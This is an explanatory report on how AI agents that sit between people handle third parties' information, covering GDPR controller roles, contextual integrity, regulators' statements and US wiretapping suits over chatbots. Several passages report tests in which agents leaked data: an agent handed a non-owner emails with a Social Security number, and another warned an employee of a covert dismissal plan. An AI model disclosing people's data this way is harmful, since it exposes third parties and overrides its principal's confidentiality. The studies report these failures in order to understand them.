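# How an AI agent should treat information that passes through it but is not meant for it

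## What an intermediary agent is and what it sees

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model works towards a goal over several steps. It calls tools such as a mail search or a customer database and uses the results to choose its next step. Companies now sell agents that sort mail, answer customers, write up meetings and hand jobs to other agents. These agents see a lot of information about people who never dealt with them, such as someone who once emailed the user or a colleague mentioned in a meeting she did not attend.

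An intermediary agent handles messages or records between other parties, or on behalf of one of them. Its principal is the person or organisation whose instructions it carries out, and a third party is anyone else whose information it sees. Third parties have usually not agreed to anything, and often do not know that the agent exists.

When language models only answered questions, an operator could protect privacy at one point, by filtering the answer. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026), a survey of research on agents and privacy, argues that agents have no such single point. Sensitive text passes through the queries an agent writes, the results it retrieves and the messages it sends to other agents, often long before there is an answer. This leaves copies of a third party's information in the tool result (the text that a search or database returns) and the context window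 (the text the model works from at a given step). There may also be copies in the agent's memory (whatever it stores and can use again in a later step or session), in the operator's logs of prompts and tool calls, and in training data, if a company later uses any of this to adjust a model.

### Four arrangements

Ana, an invented user, buys components for a manufacturer and has connected a personal AI assistant to her work mailbox, which holds 12,000 messages. In one, her colleague Marek tells her in confidence that he has been diagnosed with epilepsy and will be away until the 20th. Another contains a different employee's payslip, which the payroll office sent to Ana by mistake. A third contains a supplier's quotation, with a price that Ana's company has promised to keep confidential. Ana is the assistant's principal. Marek, the employee on the payslip and the supplier are third parties,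 as is everyone else who has written to her or is mentioned in a message.

Suppose Ana asks when the new pumps will arrive. The model writes a search query, and the mail server returns every message containing the word "pumps". Marek's is among them because it also explained who would take over the pump order. Its full text goes into the context window, and so usually onto the computers of the company that runs the model. The assistant's log records the search and its result. If the assistant then saves a note for next time ("Marek away until the 20th, epilepsy"), it creates another copy of the information, without Marek's request that Ana tell nobody. Ana gets her answer about the pumps and may never learn that the assistant retrieved and copied Marek's message.

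Commercial products already have this kind of reach. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes always-on agents, each with its own computer, that work across the apps a user chooses to connect. The *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026), published on 4 December by Ireland's privacy regulator, the Data Protection Commission, considers people in Marek's position. The regulator, which leads the European supervision of several global technology companies, observed that people who write to an agent's user probably do not know about the agent. Several companies had also planned to train models on data that their agents drew from private messages. The regulator told them that such training does not comply with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, and obtained commitments that it will not happen.

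When a furniture shop rents a website chatbot from a software vendor, the shop is the principal, because the chatbot answers on its behalf and under its instructions. A visitor who types in a complaint about a broken chair is a third party, even though she is talking to the chatbot directly. So is the disabled mother she mentions to explain why the chair matters. The visitor's words go from her browser to the vendor's servers and then, in many set-ups, to a separate company that runs the language model. The chatbot looks up her order, which adds her customer record to the context window alongside the complaint. The shop, the vendor and the model company may each end up with some version of the exchange in their logs.

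The shop may also want the agent to remember the case so that it handles the next one better. The AEPD's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), a guide from the Spanish data protection authority, discusses a nearly identical example, including whether the memory needs past customers' personal data at all. The guide also notes that when one language model serves several of an organisation's processes, its logs accumulate the prompts from all of them, including details about people who have nothing to do with one another.

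A note-taker in a meeting works for whoever added it to the call, usually one participant or that person's employer. The other participants are third parties, and so are the absent people they discuss. The agent receives the whole conversation, with no search step to narrow what it takes in. It transcribes the audio, summarizes the transcript and sends out the summary, and the recording, transcript and summary may all be kept after the meeting. Sending the summary can expose information to the wrong people, because the people on the invitation are not always the people who were in the room when someone said something delicate. *PrivacyFlow* (Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2026) reports leaks of this type in a pilot with an agent that worked across mail, calendar and notes. When a user asked it to schedule a meeting to dismiss an employee, the agent told that employee about a covert investigation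 and the plan to revoke the employee's credentials.

In the remaining arrangement, the recipient is another agent. Ana's assistant might ask a travel company's booking agent to arrange a factory visit for her and Marek. Her assistant still works for Ana, but the booking agent's principal is the travel company, which sets its standing instructions. To the booking agent, Ana and Marek are both third parties. Ana's assistant could easily include a helpful detail in the request, such as that Marek needs a taxi because his epilepsy prevents him from driving. That detail is then in the booking agent's context window, and perhaps in its memory and logs, which neither Ana nor Marek can see. Lahjouji and Colaco note that the end user cannot see the channel between agents, and that when the agents belong to different organisations, each side sees only its own half of the exchange. Several agents can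 also pool facts that reveal little separately but a lot together. If both agents belong to Ana, as when her assistant splits a job among helpers, she is the principal of each, but the information is still copied to more places.

### Reading, passing on, keeping and acting

Whoever the parties are, the agent does the same four things with information. It reads information by bringing it into its context window, passes it on by sending it to a person, a tool or another agent, and keeps it by storing it beyond the end of the task. It acts on information when something it has learned changes what it does, even if no one else learns of it, as when an assistant leaves Marek off a list of candidates for a site visit because of his diagnosis.

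Each of these acts needs its own permission. Article 4 of the GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016) lists consultation, disclosure by transmission, storage and use, among others, as separate operations in its definition of "processing". The software that grants access does not distinguish between them. When Ana connects her assistant, the mail server checks that its credential is valid and covers the mailbox. It does not check which task the assistant is doing, which messages their senders wrote in confidence, or where the text will go next. Some agents get even broader access by controlling the cursor and viewing the screen, which, as the AEPD points out, gives them the same data and possible actions as the person at the keyboard.

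Ana's right to read all her own mail does not automatically extend to an assistant acting for her. The AEPD gives some support to treating the agent as her stand-in, because it advises organisations to begin their analysis by imagining a human office assistant, or an outside travel agency, doing the same job with the same data. But even a human assistant with the password to Ana's mailbox has no licence to study a stranger's payslip, let alone discuss it with others. And while a human who glimpses the payslip leaves no transcript, an agent that opens it puts the figures into a context window and often into a log. Because reading creates a copy, anyone who lets an agent read the payslip also has to decide what happens to that copy.

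Experiments show the gap between access and permission, most clearly when an agent passes information on. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a test in which an agent managed its owner's mailbox. Sensitive details had been placed in ordinary emails without being marked as secret, and someone other than the owner tried to obtain them. The agent handed over emails containing an unredacted Social Security number and a bank account number. Nobody had broken into the mailbox, and the agent was allowed to open those emails. This was a single staged case, so it doesn't show how often such disclosures happen.

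The pilot by Staab and colleagues gives some idea of how often privacy failures happen. They ran an agent built on OpenClaw through 39 task sequences, 240 steps in all, and counted 87 failures. In 67 of these, the agent completed what the user had asked for, so a user who judged it by whether it did the job would have noticed nothing wrong.

Agents with screen access fail in a related way. Goel and Gurevych (2026), in *Capable but Careless*, tested 15 agents that operate software on a user's behalf, and 12 of them leaked information in more than half of the scenarios. In one type of failure, the agent picked up forbidden items because they were next to the task's target on the screen. The scenarios test known weak points, so the average leakage of 67.9% is not an estimate for everyday use. But the results show that an agent's ability to see information is little indication that it will handle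 it properly.

### The legal vocabulary

Under the GDPR, personal data are any information about an identified or identifiable living person, whom the law calls the data subject. Marek's message and the payslip both qualify. Because the message reveals his state of health, it also counts as "data concerning health", for which the law has stricter rules. The supplier's price is normally not personal data, since it concerns a company, but the promise Ana's employer made protects it.

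Three of the principles in Article 5 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation come up constantly with agents. Purpose limitation requires an organisation to collect personal data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, and not to process them later in ways incompatible with those purposes. The payroll office holds salary figures in order to pay people, and an assistant that used a stray payslip to advise Ana on her pay negotiation would be well outside that purpose.

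Data minimisation requires data to be adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary for the purpose. The AEPD gives the example of an agent that has to find out whether an employee is on the guest list for an event. The agent could download the list, which would mean processing every guest's details, or it could ask the organiser about the one name. Either would answer the question, and which one the agent does depends on the task's design and the instructions it received.

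Under the storage limitation principle, an organisation may keep data in a form that identifies people only for as long as the purpose requires, with exceptions for archiving, research and statistics. A note about Marek's absence, for example, is needed only until around the 20th.

These duties fall on people and organisations. The controller is whoever decides, alone or with others, why and how to process personal data. A processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. The furniture shop is ordinarily the controller for its chatbot, and a vendor that merely runs the service for the shop is its processor, though the roles are less clear if the vendor also uses the transcripts for its own purposes. The controller may not be the agent's principal. Ana instructs her assistant, but her employer most likely decides what her work mailbox is for. The GDPR exempts purely personal or household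 activity, so it may not apply to a private person who runs an assistant over a purely personal mailbox. That exemption covers only the user's own processing, and the company behind the assistant may still have duties.

This report uses "third party" to mean anyone whose information the agent sees but who is not its principal. The GDPR defines the term more narrowly, as someone other than the data subject, the controller, the processor and the people working under their authority. Marek is the data subject of his own message, so under the GDPR he is not a third party to it. The report's meaning is closer to how the Data Protection Commission speaks of people who write to an agent's user.

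These definitions come from the text legislators adopted in 2016, and amendments are now under negotiation. According to White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, the member states agreed in October 2026 to negotiate to keep the existing definition of personal data.

### Contextual integrity

Legal principles require Ana's employer to have a purpose and stick to it. They are less helpful when the assistant has to decide whether a particular detail in a message may go to a particular person. A mailbox makes this decision harder because it mixes information from settings that people otherwise keep apart, such as health and work, or one supplier's terms and another's. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) calls the transfer of information between such settings a particularly acute risk of agents, and describes how a startup's agent inadvertently disclosed confidential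 details of a possible company acquisition in 2025.

The usual framework for this is contextual integrity, a theory of privacy from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. It defines privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information, meaning flow that fits the norms of its social context. For example, a patient's symptoms should reach the doctor but not the patient's employer. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, expressly refuses to equate privacy with secrecy or data minimisation, so the same flow can be judged differently under the theory and under the GDPR. An agent that reads more than it needs has a problem under Article 5 of the GDPR even if the flow meets everyone's expectations.

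Five parameters describe a flow: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the transmission principle. The transmission principle is the condition under which the information moves, such as the subject's consent, a promise of confidence, a legal requirement or a sale. Nissenbaum insists on stating all five, and cites two large survey experiments in which people who read an incomplete description of an information practice filled in the gaps in different ways.

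Suppose a project manager emails Ana, copying the whole team, to ask why the pump order is late. Her AI assistant drafts a reply to everyone explaining that Marek is away until the 20th after an epilepsy diagnosis.

| Parameter | Marek's message to Ana | The assistant's draft reply |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Marek | The assistant, writing for Ana |
| Recipient | Ana | The whole project team |
| Subject | Marek | Marek |
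| Type of information | Diagnosis and dates of absence | Diagnosis and dates of absence |
| Transmission principle | In confidence, so that Ana can plan | Routine status update |

The draft is true, and it keeps the same subject and type of information, but it changes the recipient and the transmission principle. In the method that Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider describe in *Interactive Glossary*, the analyst identifies the context, describes the flow, finds the norms that govern it, and compares the flow with those norms. The flow may conform to the norms, breach them, or fall into what they call a lacuna, where no existing norm covers the case. Among colleagues, a health matter told in confidence normally stays with the person who heard it, so the draft is a breach. The analyst then evaluates the breach further by weighing the interests at stake, wider moral and political values, and the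 purposes of the context. The team has a real interest in knowing when Marek will be back, and a reply that gave only the date would meet that interest and probably conform to the norms.

Custom has not yet settled whether Marek's message gained a new recipient earlier, when the assistant first read it. Someone who regards the assistant as a kind of mail filter will say that the recipient is still Ana, while someone who considers the copies on the model company's servers will see a new recipient. Marek could hardly have had that recipient in mind if, as the Data Protection Commission thinks likely, he did not know the agent existed. The answer may well depend on what happens to those copies.

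The payslip is simpler, because its arrival in Ana's mailbox was already a breach and doesn't justify the assistant sending it anywhere except, perhaps, back to payroll. The supplier's price is not personal information, so strictly the theory doesn't cover it, but the five parameters still describe it well enough. The transmission principle was confidence, and a draft quoting the price to a rival supplier would break it.

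The parameters work less well when an agent acts on information without passing it on. If the assistant quietly leaves Marek off the site visit, there is no new flow of information to assess. Nissenbaum reports that the computer scientist Anupam Datta, who worked with her on formalising the theory, has urged her to add a sixth parameter for how information is used, because American health and financial privacy rules so often depend on it. In 2019 she said she was "increasingly persuaded" that the addition might be necessary.

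## Settling whose purpose binds the agent under European law

Purpose limitation and data minimisation both depend on whose purpose counts, and in law an agent has no purpose of its own. Britain's Information Commissioner's Office wrote in *Data protection and privacy risks*, a chapter of its January 2026 report on agentic AI, that organisations may try to blame an agent for errors but remain responsible for how they use personal information. So before anyone can judge whether Ana's assistant should have opened Marek's message, they have to establish who the assistant was working for at that moment, since it was not necessarily Ana.

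### Assigning the roles

The controller's purpose limits everyone who handles data on the controller's behalf. The way to find the controller is to take one operation at a time, because the same company can be a processor when it searches Ana's mailbox for her and a controller when it trains a model on what it found. For each operation, a builder or reviewer can ask:

1. Who decided what the operation is for? That person or organisation is normally the controller, and two that decide together are joint controllers.
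2. Who decided how to carry it out? The controller settles which data to use, about whom, for how long, and who may see them. A processor may choose technical details, such as the software, and still be a processor.
3. Does the provider also use the data for an end of its own? If so, it is a controller for that use, whatever the contract calls it.
4. Is the user a private person acting for purely personal or household reasons? If so, the GDPR does not bind the user, but it still binds the provider.

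The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, distinguishes the controller's choices from technical details in its 2021 guidelines on controllers and processors. Article 28(10) of the GDPR contains the rule about a provider's own purposes.

| Operation | Whose purpose | Role of the AI provider |
|---|---|---|
| Ana searches her work mail with an assistant her employer supplied | The employer's | Processor |
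| Ana searches a purely personal mailbox at home | Ana's, but she is exempt | Bound by the GDPR, in a role that is open to argument |
| The furniture shop's chatbot answers a complaint | The shop's | Processor |
| A provider trains its own model on the mail or the complaints | The provider's | Controller |

In the work case, the employer decided that staff would use the assistant for business mail, so the provider may do only what the employer's instructions cover. A separate company that runs the language model is usually a further processor under the same limits. The employer's purpose also has to be narrow enough to rule out some uses of the data. The ICO sees a risk that organisations will define purposes so broadly that they cover everything an agent might do, and the AEPD says that using an AI agent is not a purpose in itself. A purpose such as "answering staff questions about orders"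 would not justify opening a payslip, which "running an assistant" would allow along with the rest of the mailbox.

The roles are harder to assign if Ana connected an assistant from her own consumer account without asking anyone. Her employer then has no contract with the provider, and the provider's consumer terms may let it use the text for its own purposes, so the provider would look much less like a processor. The employer would still struggle to deny responsibility for a search that Ana ran to do her job. The ICO warns that employees who try out agents at work may quickly find themselves processing personal information in ways nobody anticipated.

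The furniture shop can't hand over its responsibility as controller by buying the whole chatbot service from one supplier. The AEPD expects the shop to map where the data go, identify every company that receives them, including the supplier's subcontractors, and record each company's role.

The AEPD classifies the outside services an agent calls by what they receive and why. A service that supplies opening hours or share prices, and cannot link the request to a user, has no role under data protection law. A translation service or language model that receives personal data as part of the task is a processor. It is also a processor if the text contains no personal data but the service links the request to a user, for instance to save the context of the conversation. When an agent fetches an employee's billing information from a car rental company, the data move between two controllers, because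 the rental company holds them for its own business. The travel company in Ana's factory visit is probably also a controller. Once it has Marek's details, it is responsible for what its booking agent does with them, and Ana's employer is responsible for having sent them.

Agents can also create new relationships without anyone noticing. The AEPD warns that an agent may accept a website's terms, or consent to some further use of data, while only trying to reach a page. The agency would not allow an agent to give consent automatically without some kind of control.

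The roles also determine who needs a legal justification and who has to inform people. If an agent replaces an employee who booked travel, and queries the same services with the same data, the AEPD sees no additional processing and therefore requires no new legal basis. Any processing the agent adds does need one, and if it involves health data, it must also fall under an exception to the general ban in Article 9 of the GDPR. If the text now goes to another company's language model, the controller has to tell the people concerned about this new recipient. The ICO likewise requires an organisation to inform people when it has no direct relationship with them and got their information from someone else. It calls processing their data without telling them "invisible processing", because people who don't know about a use of their data cannot exercise their rights over it.

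### The Spanish and British documents

Neither the AEPD's guide nor the ICO's report is a binding decision. The Spanish guide, version 1.1 of February 2026, is for controllers and processors that are considering agents. The AEPD presents it as an introduction and says its analysis of the technology is still developing. It treats an agent as one possible means of carrying out an existing activity and examines what changes when an organisation adopts one. The changes it lists include more companies involved, data about people who were never meant to be part of the activity, copies kept in more places, and new purposes. The guide then lists measures for controlling what agents can access and retain, and for testing them.

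The guide leaves out two subjects that matter a good deal to third parties. It does not cover agents in the home, although the AEPD says compliance questions may arise there too, or the development of language models, even when the training data come from agent services.

The ICO applies the UK GDPR, the version of the law that Britain kept after leaving the EU, so its views do not bind EU regulators. Its report partly forecasts what agents may do over the next few years, including finding new uses for information that an organisation collected for another reason. The ICO concedes that developers and deployers will not fully control how such agents behave, but says they still control whether to deploy them and how much risk to accept, and so keep their obligations as controllers. A code of practice on AI and automated decision-making is to set out more specific expectations.

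### When the provider uses the data for itself

The closest European decision on an intermediary that exceeded its instructions concerns a marketing company, not an AI agent. Mobius Solutions, an Israeli firm, worked for the music streaming service Deezer. France's data protection regulator, the CNIL, fined Mobius €1 million on 11 December 2025. The case followed a leak that put the names, ages, email addresses and listening habits of Deezer users on the dark web (Botchorichvili, *France*).

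Mobius kept a copy of data on more than 46 million users after its contract ended, when it should have deleted it. The European Data Protection Board's case summary, *Data breach*, lists this as a breach of Article 28 of the GDPR. It lists a separate breach of Article 29, which forbids a processor to act without the controller's instructions, because Mobius copied and used Deezer's data on its own initiative. Mobius did this to improve its own services, according to EBN Law's *Israeli-based marketing company fined by CNIL with 1€ million under GDPR*. Mobius argued that employees had copied the data without management's knowledge, but the CNIL rejected this because a processor is responsible for its staff and internal controls.

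The contract did not help Mobius either. According to *Data breach*, the account by the French regulator CNIL, no clause allowed the company to use the data for such a purpose without prior instruction. It also did not matter that Mobius had no establishment in the EU, which is relevant to shops whose chatbot vendor or model company is abroad.

The people in Deezer's files had signed up for music and had probably never heard of Mobius. The furniture shop's customers are in much the same position with the chatbot's vendor. If, without the shop's instructions, that vendor keeps old transcripts and uses them to improve its product for other shops, it does what the CNIL punished. The AEPD accepts that a provider's additional uses, such as retraining a model, may sometimes be lawful. But the provider then needs its own legal basis, and the shop has to read the terms, assess the risk to its customers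 and consider whether another supplier would be suitable.

In its statement of 4 December 2026, Ireland's Data Protection Commission applied the same concern directly to AI agents. It had spent several weeks discussing agents and "other personalised intelligence tools" with global technology companies. It objected categorically under the GDPR to training models on private messages, calling the practice "a serious intrusion into the private space of users and non-users". It described the companies' promises to drop their plans as "clear commitments", and said it would work to see them kept and take further action where necessary.

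Its position is less absolute on special category data, the legal term for health information and other data that Article 9 protects. Companies may not train on these data "unless in full compliance with the GDPR". Several have committed not to use them, and talks with the companies continue. This could matter to someone who connects an agent to a health app. Records in the app are not necessarily private communications, so the categorical objection may not apply to them, and the company would have to show that it meets the stricter conditions for health data.

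The statement names no company and does not reproduce the commitments, so an outsider can't check whether a particular product complies. It also does not specify which GDPR provision the training would breach. It gives email and direct messages as examples of private communication services, but does not say whether a work mailbox like Ana's, a meeting transcript, or a note the agent wrote after reading a message also counts. A company could stop training on Marek's email and still train on the assistant's summary of it, which contains the same diagnosis. The regulator's reasoning seems to cover the summary too, since training on it is no less intrusive, but the statement does not make this clear.

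The regulator also limited the statement to model training. It did not say whether an agent may lawfully read messages from people who don't know the agent is there, how long a company may keep those messages, or who should inform the senders. It left other questions about agents to ongoing work with its European counterparts. Its closing advice, that individuals can opt out of training, is of little use to Marek because he doesn't know there is anything to opt out of.

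All this came from talks with companies, without a formal decision, fine or order. The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), a report on five years of supervising AI products, describes a voluntary model, separate from formal inquiries, that lets the regulator influence products before companies launch them in Europe. This approach stopped the training plans within weeks, but it produces no published reasoning for a court to test or for companies outside the talks to follow.

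### The household exemption

Suppose a friend writes to Ana's personal address about his divorce, and she asks an assistant to find his new phone number. The household exemption in Article 2 of the GDPR covers this search. Recital 18, in the law's preamble, lists correspondence and keeping addresses as examples of household activity. Ana therefore has no obligations to her friend under the GDPR. The exemption would not cover a search of the same mailbox for a side business, because the activity must have no connection to professional or commercial work.

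The company behind the assistant is not exempt, because under the recital the law still applies to controllers or processors that provide the means for personal or household activities. If the company trains a model on the friend's message, it does so for its own benefit and is a controller, even if Ana connected the mailbox for purely private reasons. The Irish regulator's objection fits this reading, since the objection also covers the private space of non-users.

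The company's duties to the friend are less clear when it only finds the phone number. It may be a processor that carries out Ana's wishes. It would then have to keep the data secure, but nobody would have a controller's duties to justify reading the message, tell the friend about it or answer a request for a copy. Alternatively, the company may itself be a controller, with all these duties towards people it has never dealt with and may be unable to contact without reading more of Ana's mail.

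Recital 18 mentions both roles without favouring either. The ICO's discussion of personal assistants suggests that the supplier should bear more responsibility. Few people could build such an agent, and the ICO doubts that the public has the knowledge or skills to maintain its safeguards. It therefore expects suppliers to build in good governance before they sell the agent. It also warns that an assistant that draws on many services can accumulate extensive personal information, including about third parties.

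There is a good argument for going further and treating the provider of a consumer assistant as a controller for much of what the assistant does. The provider typically decides how much of a mailbox the agent copies, how long to keep the logs and which other companies receive the text, and the European guidelines treat those decisions as a controller's. The argument is weaker if the service lets the user make them, and it does not apply if Ana runs the agent and its model on her own computer and no provider receives anything.

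### Chatbots that people address directly

Three further decisions concern people who typed information into a chatbot themselves, and none involved an agent reading someone else's messages. Two are still useful because they deal with sensitive information that a company receives without asking for it.

My AI is a ChatGPT-based chatbot in the messaging app Snapchat. Before first using it, people had to confirm a notice saying that it might use the information they shared to improve Snap Inc.'s products and personalise their experience, including advertisements. A federation of German consumer organisations sued Snap Group Limited, the London subsidiary that contracts with German users. On 17 September 2026 the regional court in Cologne upheld the claim in full. Landgericht Köln's *33 O 120/24* (2026) forbids the subsidiary to process personal data from My AI for advertising as the notice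 described unless it has a legal basis. Each breach could cost up to €250,000.

Snap's subsidiary first argued that it was not the controller because only its American parent collected data. It also relied on legitimate interests, a legal basis that requires no consent but requires the company to weigh its interests against those of the people affected. Finally, it denied processing any sensitive data. The court rejected all three arguments, and its ruling on sensitive data has the widest implications.

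Föhlisch quotes that part of the judgment in *LG Köln*. The court found that the chatbot encouraged people to share personal information by inviting them to ask all sorts of questions. Snap had advised users elsewhere not to enter sensitive details, but the court considered this a non-binding suggestion on a page most users would never read. It also gave weight to Snapchat being open to children from the age of 13, who are less aware of the risks. Article 9 therefore applied even though users volunteered the information, and Snap could not rely on legitimate interests in place of the explicit consent it had failed to obtain. Citing the EU's Court of Justice, the judges added that the same applies when a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together.

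The court's order is narrower than Föhlisch's headline that chatbots may process sensitive data only with consent. Rijo (2026), in *Snap faces up to 250,000 euros per breach over My AI chats*, notes that each prohibition covers only the conduct shown in a particular screenshot, and that the one for My AI concerns advertising. It does not forbid the chatbot to answer a question that mentions an illness. The judgment was not yet final when Hesse (2026), in *Landgericht Köln*, reported on it on 16 October, although the consumer federation can enforce it provisionally if it deposits security. The case began with a warning letter in October 2023, so this first ruling took nearly three years.

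On 17 November 2026 the Belgian regulator, the Autorité de protection des données, published a decision on model training, *L’APD ordonnne à une application « Chatbot » de se conformer au RGPD*. It concerns an unnamed app in which people create personalised chatbots. The regulator allowed the company to train on users' ordinary conversation under legitimate interests, because training made the answers more coherent, the company had put safeguards in place, and users could reasonably expect such a use. For sensitive data, such as information that reveals someone's health, sexual orientation or religion, the company needed explicit consent, which it did not have. It had also not been open enough about what it did with that data. The regulator issued a reprimand and gave the company four months to comply, after which it would owe €1,000 a day for each of two breaches. The parties had 30 days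 to appeal.

The Italian decision is the least relevant to third parties because it sought to protect the chatbot's own users. In 2025 Italy's regulator, the Garante, fined Luka, the American company that runs the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million. It found that Luka had not identified a proper legal basis for its data processing, had given users inadequate information and had no effective age checks.

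The Belgian regulator's reasoning on ordinary conversation does not transfer easily to Ana's assistant. It depended partly on what chatbot users can expect, and someone who emails Ana is not using a chatbot. Marek had no such expectation even when he sent a routine message about pump deliveries. This may be why the Irish regulator could object to training on private communications altogether while the Belgian regulator accepted training on ordinary chats.

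Consent is a bigger difficulty. In both the Snap case and the Belgian one, the company could in principle put things right by asking its users for explicit consent, but neither Ana nor the assistant's provider can consent for Marek. The same problem arises when a visitor to the furniture shop volunteers that her mother is disabled. On the Cologne court's reasoning, the shop can't escape Article 9 by saying that it never asked for the information. The visitor could agree to the use of her own health data, but not her mother's. Article 9 has other exceptions, and Ana's employer may well find one in employment law for managing Marek's sick leave, but it is hard to see one that would let the shop's vendor use the mother's disability for advertising or training. It would be safer to design the chatbot to use the remark only to deal with the broken chair, so that nobody needs the mother's consent.

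### Legal privilege

Information that passes to an AI provider can lose legal protection under rules other than the GDPR. On 12 June 2026, a judge at the Rotterdam District Court ruled on a message that a criminal suspect had drafted with ChatGPT and meant to send to his lawyer, which investigators had found while examining seized devices. Correspondence with a lawyer is normally privileged, so the authorities may not use it. CMS's *one prompt can cost you privilege*, a law firm's commentary on the case, reads the ruling as confirming that privilege can be lost when someone compromises the confidentiality of such correspondence, including by putting it into a consumer AI tool.

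The suspect typed the text into ChatGPT himself, whereas an intermediary agent may pass on such text without anyone deciding that it should. If the company's lawyer has written to Ana about a dispute over the pumps, a search for "pumps" returns the lawyer's advice along with the delivery dates, and the assistant sends both to the company that runs the model. CMS's warning is about consumer tools, and an employer could argue that a provider bound by contract to confidentiality and to the employer's instructions is more like its existing email host. Until a court accepts that argument, an employer has good reason to keep its lawyers' messages out of the assistant's search results.

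## When a chatbot provider counts as an eavesdropper in United States law

In the United States, a provider that trains models on people's private messages may be sued as a wiretapper. Most of these lawsuits rely on the California Invasion of Privacy Act (CIPA), a criminal statute that the state passed in 1967 with telephones in mind. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for $5,000 per violation or three times their actual damages, whichever is greater, even if they suffered no actual damages. A provider whose chatbot handles thousands of conversations could therefore owe millions of dollars.

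### Sections 631 and 632

Section 631 has four clauses, which the Northern District of California's *Taylor v. ConverseNow Technologies, Inc* (2025), a federal court order about a restaurant's telephone assistant, sets out in full. In short, it is an offence to:

1. tap a telegraph or telephone line;
2. read, or try to read or learn, the contents of a message in transit without the consent of all parties;
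3. use information obtained in either of these ways; or
4. help someone else do any of this.

The second clause matters most for website chatbots because federal courts regularly apply it to the internet but have largely confined the first to telephones. Under the fourth clause, a furniture shop could be taken to court for something its chatbot vendor did.

Section 632 forbids using an electronic device to eavesdrop on or record a confidential communication without the consent of all parties. A communication is confidential if one of the parties can reasonably expect that nobody is overhearing or recording it. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 690 (Caballero)* (2026), an analysis written for California's legislators, courts generally presume that internet messages are not confidential, partly because writing leaves a record that is easy to share.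 A promise of privacy can overcome the presumption. Flo, an app that tracks reproductive health, had promised users not to disclose their health information, but Meta received it through software in the app. A jury found that Meta had violated section 632.

Both sections protect the parties to a conversation, but the conversation may also concern other people. When the visitor to the furniture shop mentions her mother's disability, the parties are the visitor and the shop, and neither section requires anyone to get the mother's consent.

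A party cannot eavesdrop on its own conversation, and two California cases show the limits of this rule. In Rogers v. Ulrich (1975), a man taped his own telephone call and later played the tape to others. The court found no violation, because each party to a call knows that the other is listening. In Ribas v. Clark (1985), a woman had someone secretly listen in while she talked to her former husband. California's Supreme Court allowed the claim against the listener. It distinguished repeating a conversation afterwards from sending it live to "an unannounced second auditor", which could be a person or a machine.

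American courts call an outsider who listens in on a conversation a third party. A shop is a party to its own chats with customers, so the dispute is about whether its chatbot vendor is more like a tape recorder the shop uses or a person secretly listening in.

### The extension test and the capability test

Graham v. Noom (2021) is the leading case for the extension test. Noom had rented software from FullStory to record visitors' keystrokes, clicks and scrolling on its website. The judge compared the software to the tape recorder in Rogers. FullStory stored the recordings for Noom to analyse, and nobody alleged that FullStory had used them itself, so it was an extension of its customer.

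Javier v. Assurance IQ (2023) concerned similar software, but the judge counted the vendor as an outsider if it was capable of using the recordings for some other purpose, even if it had never done so. A few judges have asked only whether the vendor is a separate company, which would make every vendor an outsider.

The extension test makes sense because a shop may keep a record of its own chats, and it would be odd for it to lose that freedom by renting the software instead of writing it. The capability test could also cover almost any cloud service. A company that hosts a help desk or a mail system usually holds readable copies of its customers' messages and could technically use them for something else. If that is enough, a vendor that only does its job is an outsider under a criminal statute because of something it has never done. In Gladstone v. Amazon Web Services (2024), which concerned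 calls to the bank Capital One, the judge relied partly on the lack of evidence that Amazon's service was *incapable* of any other use. Few vendors could prove that. Amazon's terms, however, did expressly allow it to use the content to improve its AI.

The capability test fits the wording of section 631 better. The second clause punishes reading and the third punishes use, so if a vendor counted as an outsider only once it had used the data, the third clause would add little. The court in Ribas treated the secret listening itself as the wrong and did not ask what the listener meant to do with the conversation. A caller also has no way of knowing what a vendor does with a recording, and the vendor can change its mind after the call.

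Defenders of the capability test can also reply that being an outsider is not itself an offence, because a plaintiff still has to show that the vendor deliberately read the message, in transit and without consent. This argument is good for a company that only stores messages, but weaker for the vendor of an AI chatbot, whose software has to process each message as it arrives in order to reply. A sensible compromise for such a vendor would be to ask whether its contracts and the way it has set up its systems actually leave it free to use the conversations.

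### Chat suits up to 2023

Most of these rulings decide a motion to dismiss, for which the judge assumes that everything in the complaint is true and asks only whether it would amount to a violation. If the complaint survives, the plaintiff can seek evidence, but the ruling does not find the company liable. At summary judgment, which comes later, a judge examines the evidence and decides whether there is anything for a jury to resolve.

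Early suits over website chat mostly failed because the plaintiffs alleged too little about the vendor. In *Byars v. Hot Topic*, *Licea v. American Eagle Outfitters* and *Cody v. Boscov's*, all from 2023, the courts found no allegation that the vendor had used the chats to benefit anyone but its client. *Garcia v. Build.com, Inc.* (S.D. Cal. 2024) records a July 2023 dismissal on much the same ground.

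Yockey v. Salesforce concerned chat software that Salesforce supplied to other companies. In 2023 the judge adopted the capability test but found the complaint inadequate because it did not show that Salesforce could do more with the chats than pass them to its client. The plaintiff added details of how Salesforce trained AI models on the conversations, and in 2024 the judge let the amended complaint proceed.

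### The 2025 rulings

Ambriz v. Google proceeded similarly. Google's Cloud Contact Center AI answers customer service calls with a virtual agent. If the agent transfers the caller to an employee, the software keeps monitoring the call and assists the employee in real time. Callers to Verizon, Hulu and other companies said nobody had told them that Google was involved. In June 2024, a federal judge in the Northern District of California dismissed the first complaint but allowed the plaintiffs to amend it (Inside Class Actions, *California Federal Court Dismisses Complaint Accusing Google of Wiretapping Customer Service Calls*, 2024).

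On 10 February 2025 the judge denied Google's motion to dismiss the new version of the complaint. She applied the capability test and found the callers had adequately alleged that Google could use their calls to improve its AI models. ZwillGen's *Federal Judge Allows Google Customer Service AI Class Action to Proceed* (2025) warns vendors that such an allegation may be enough to survive a motion to dismiss, even if they never use the data.

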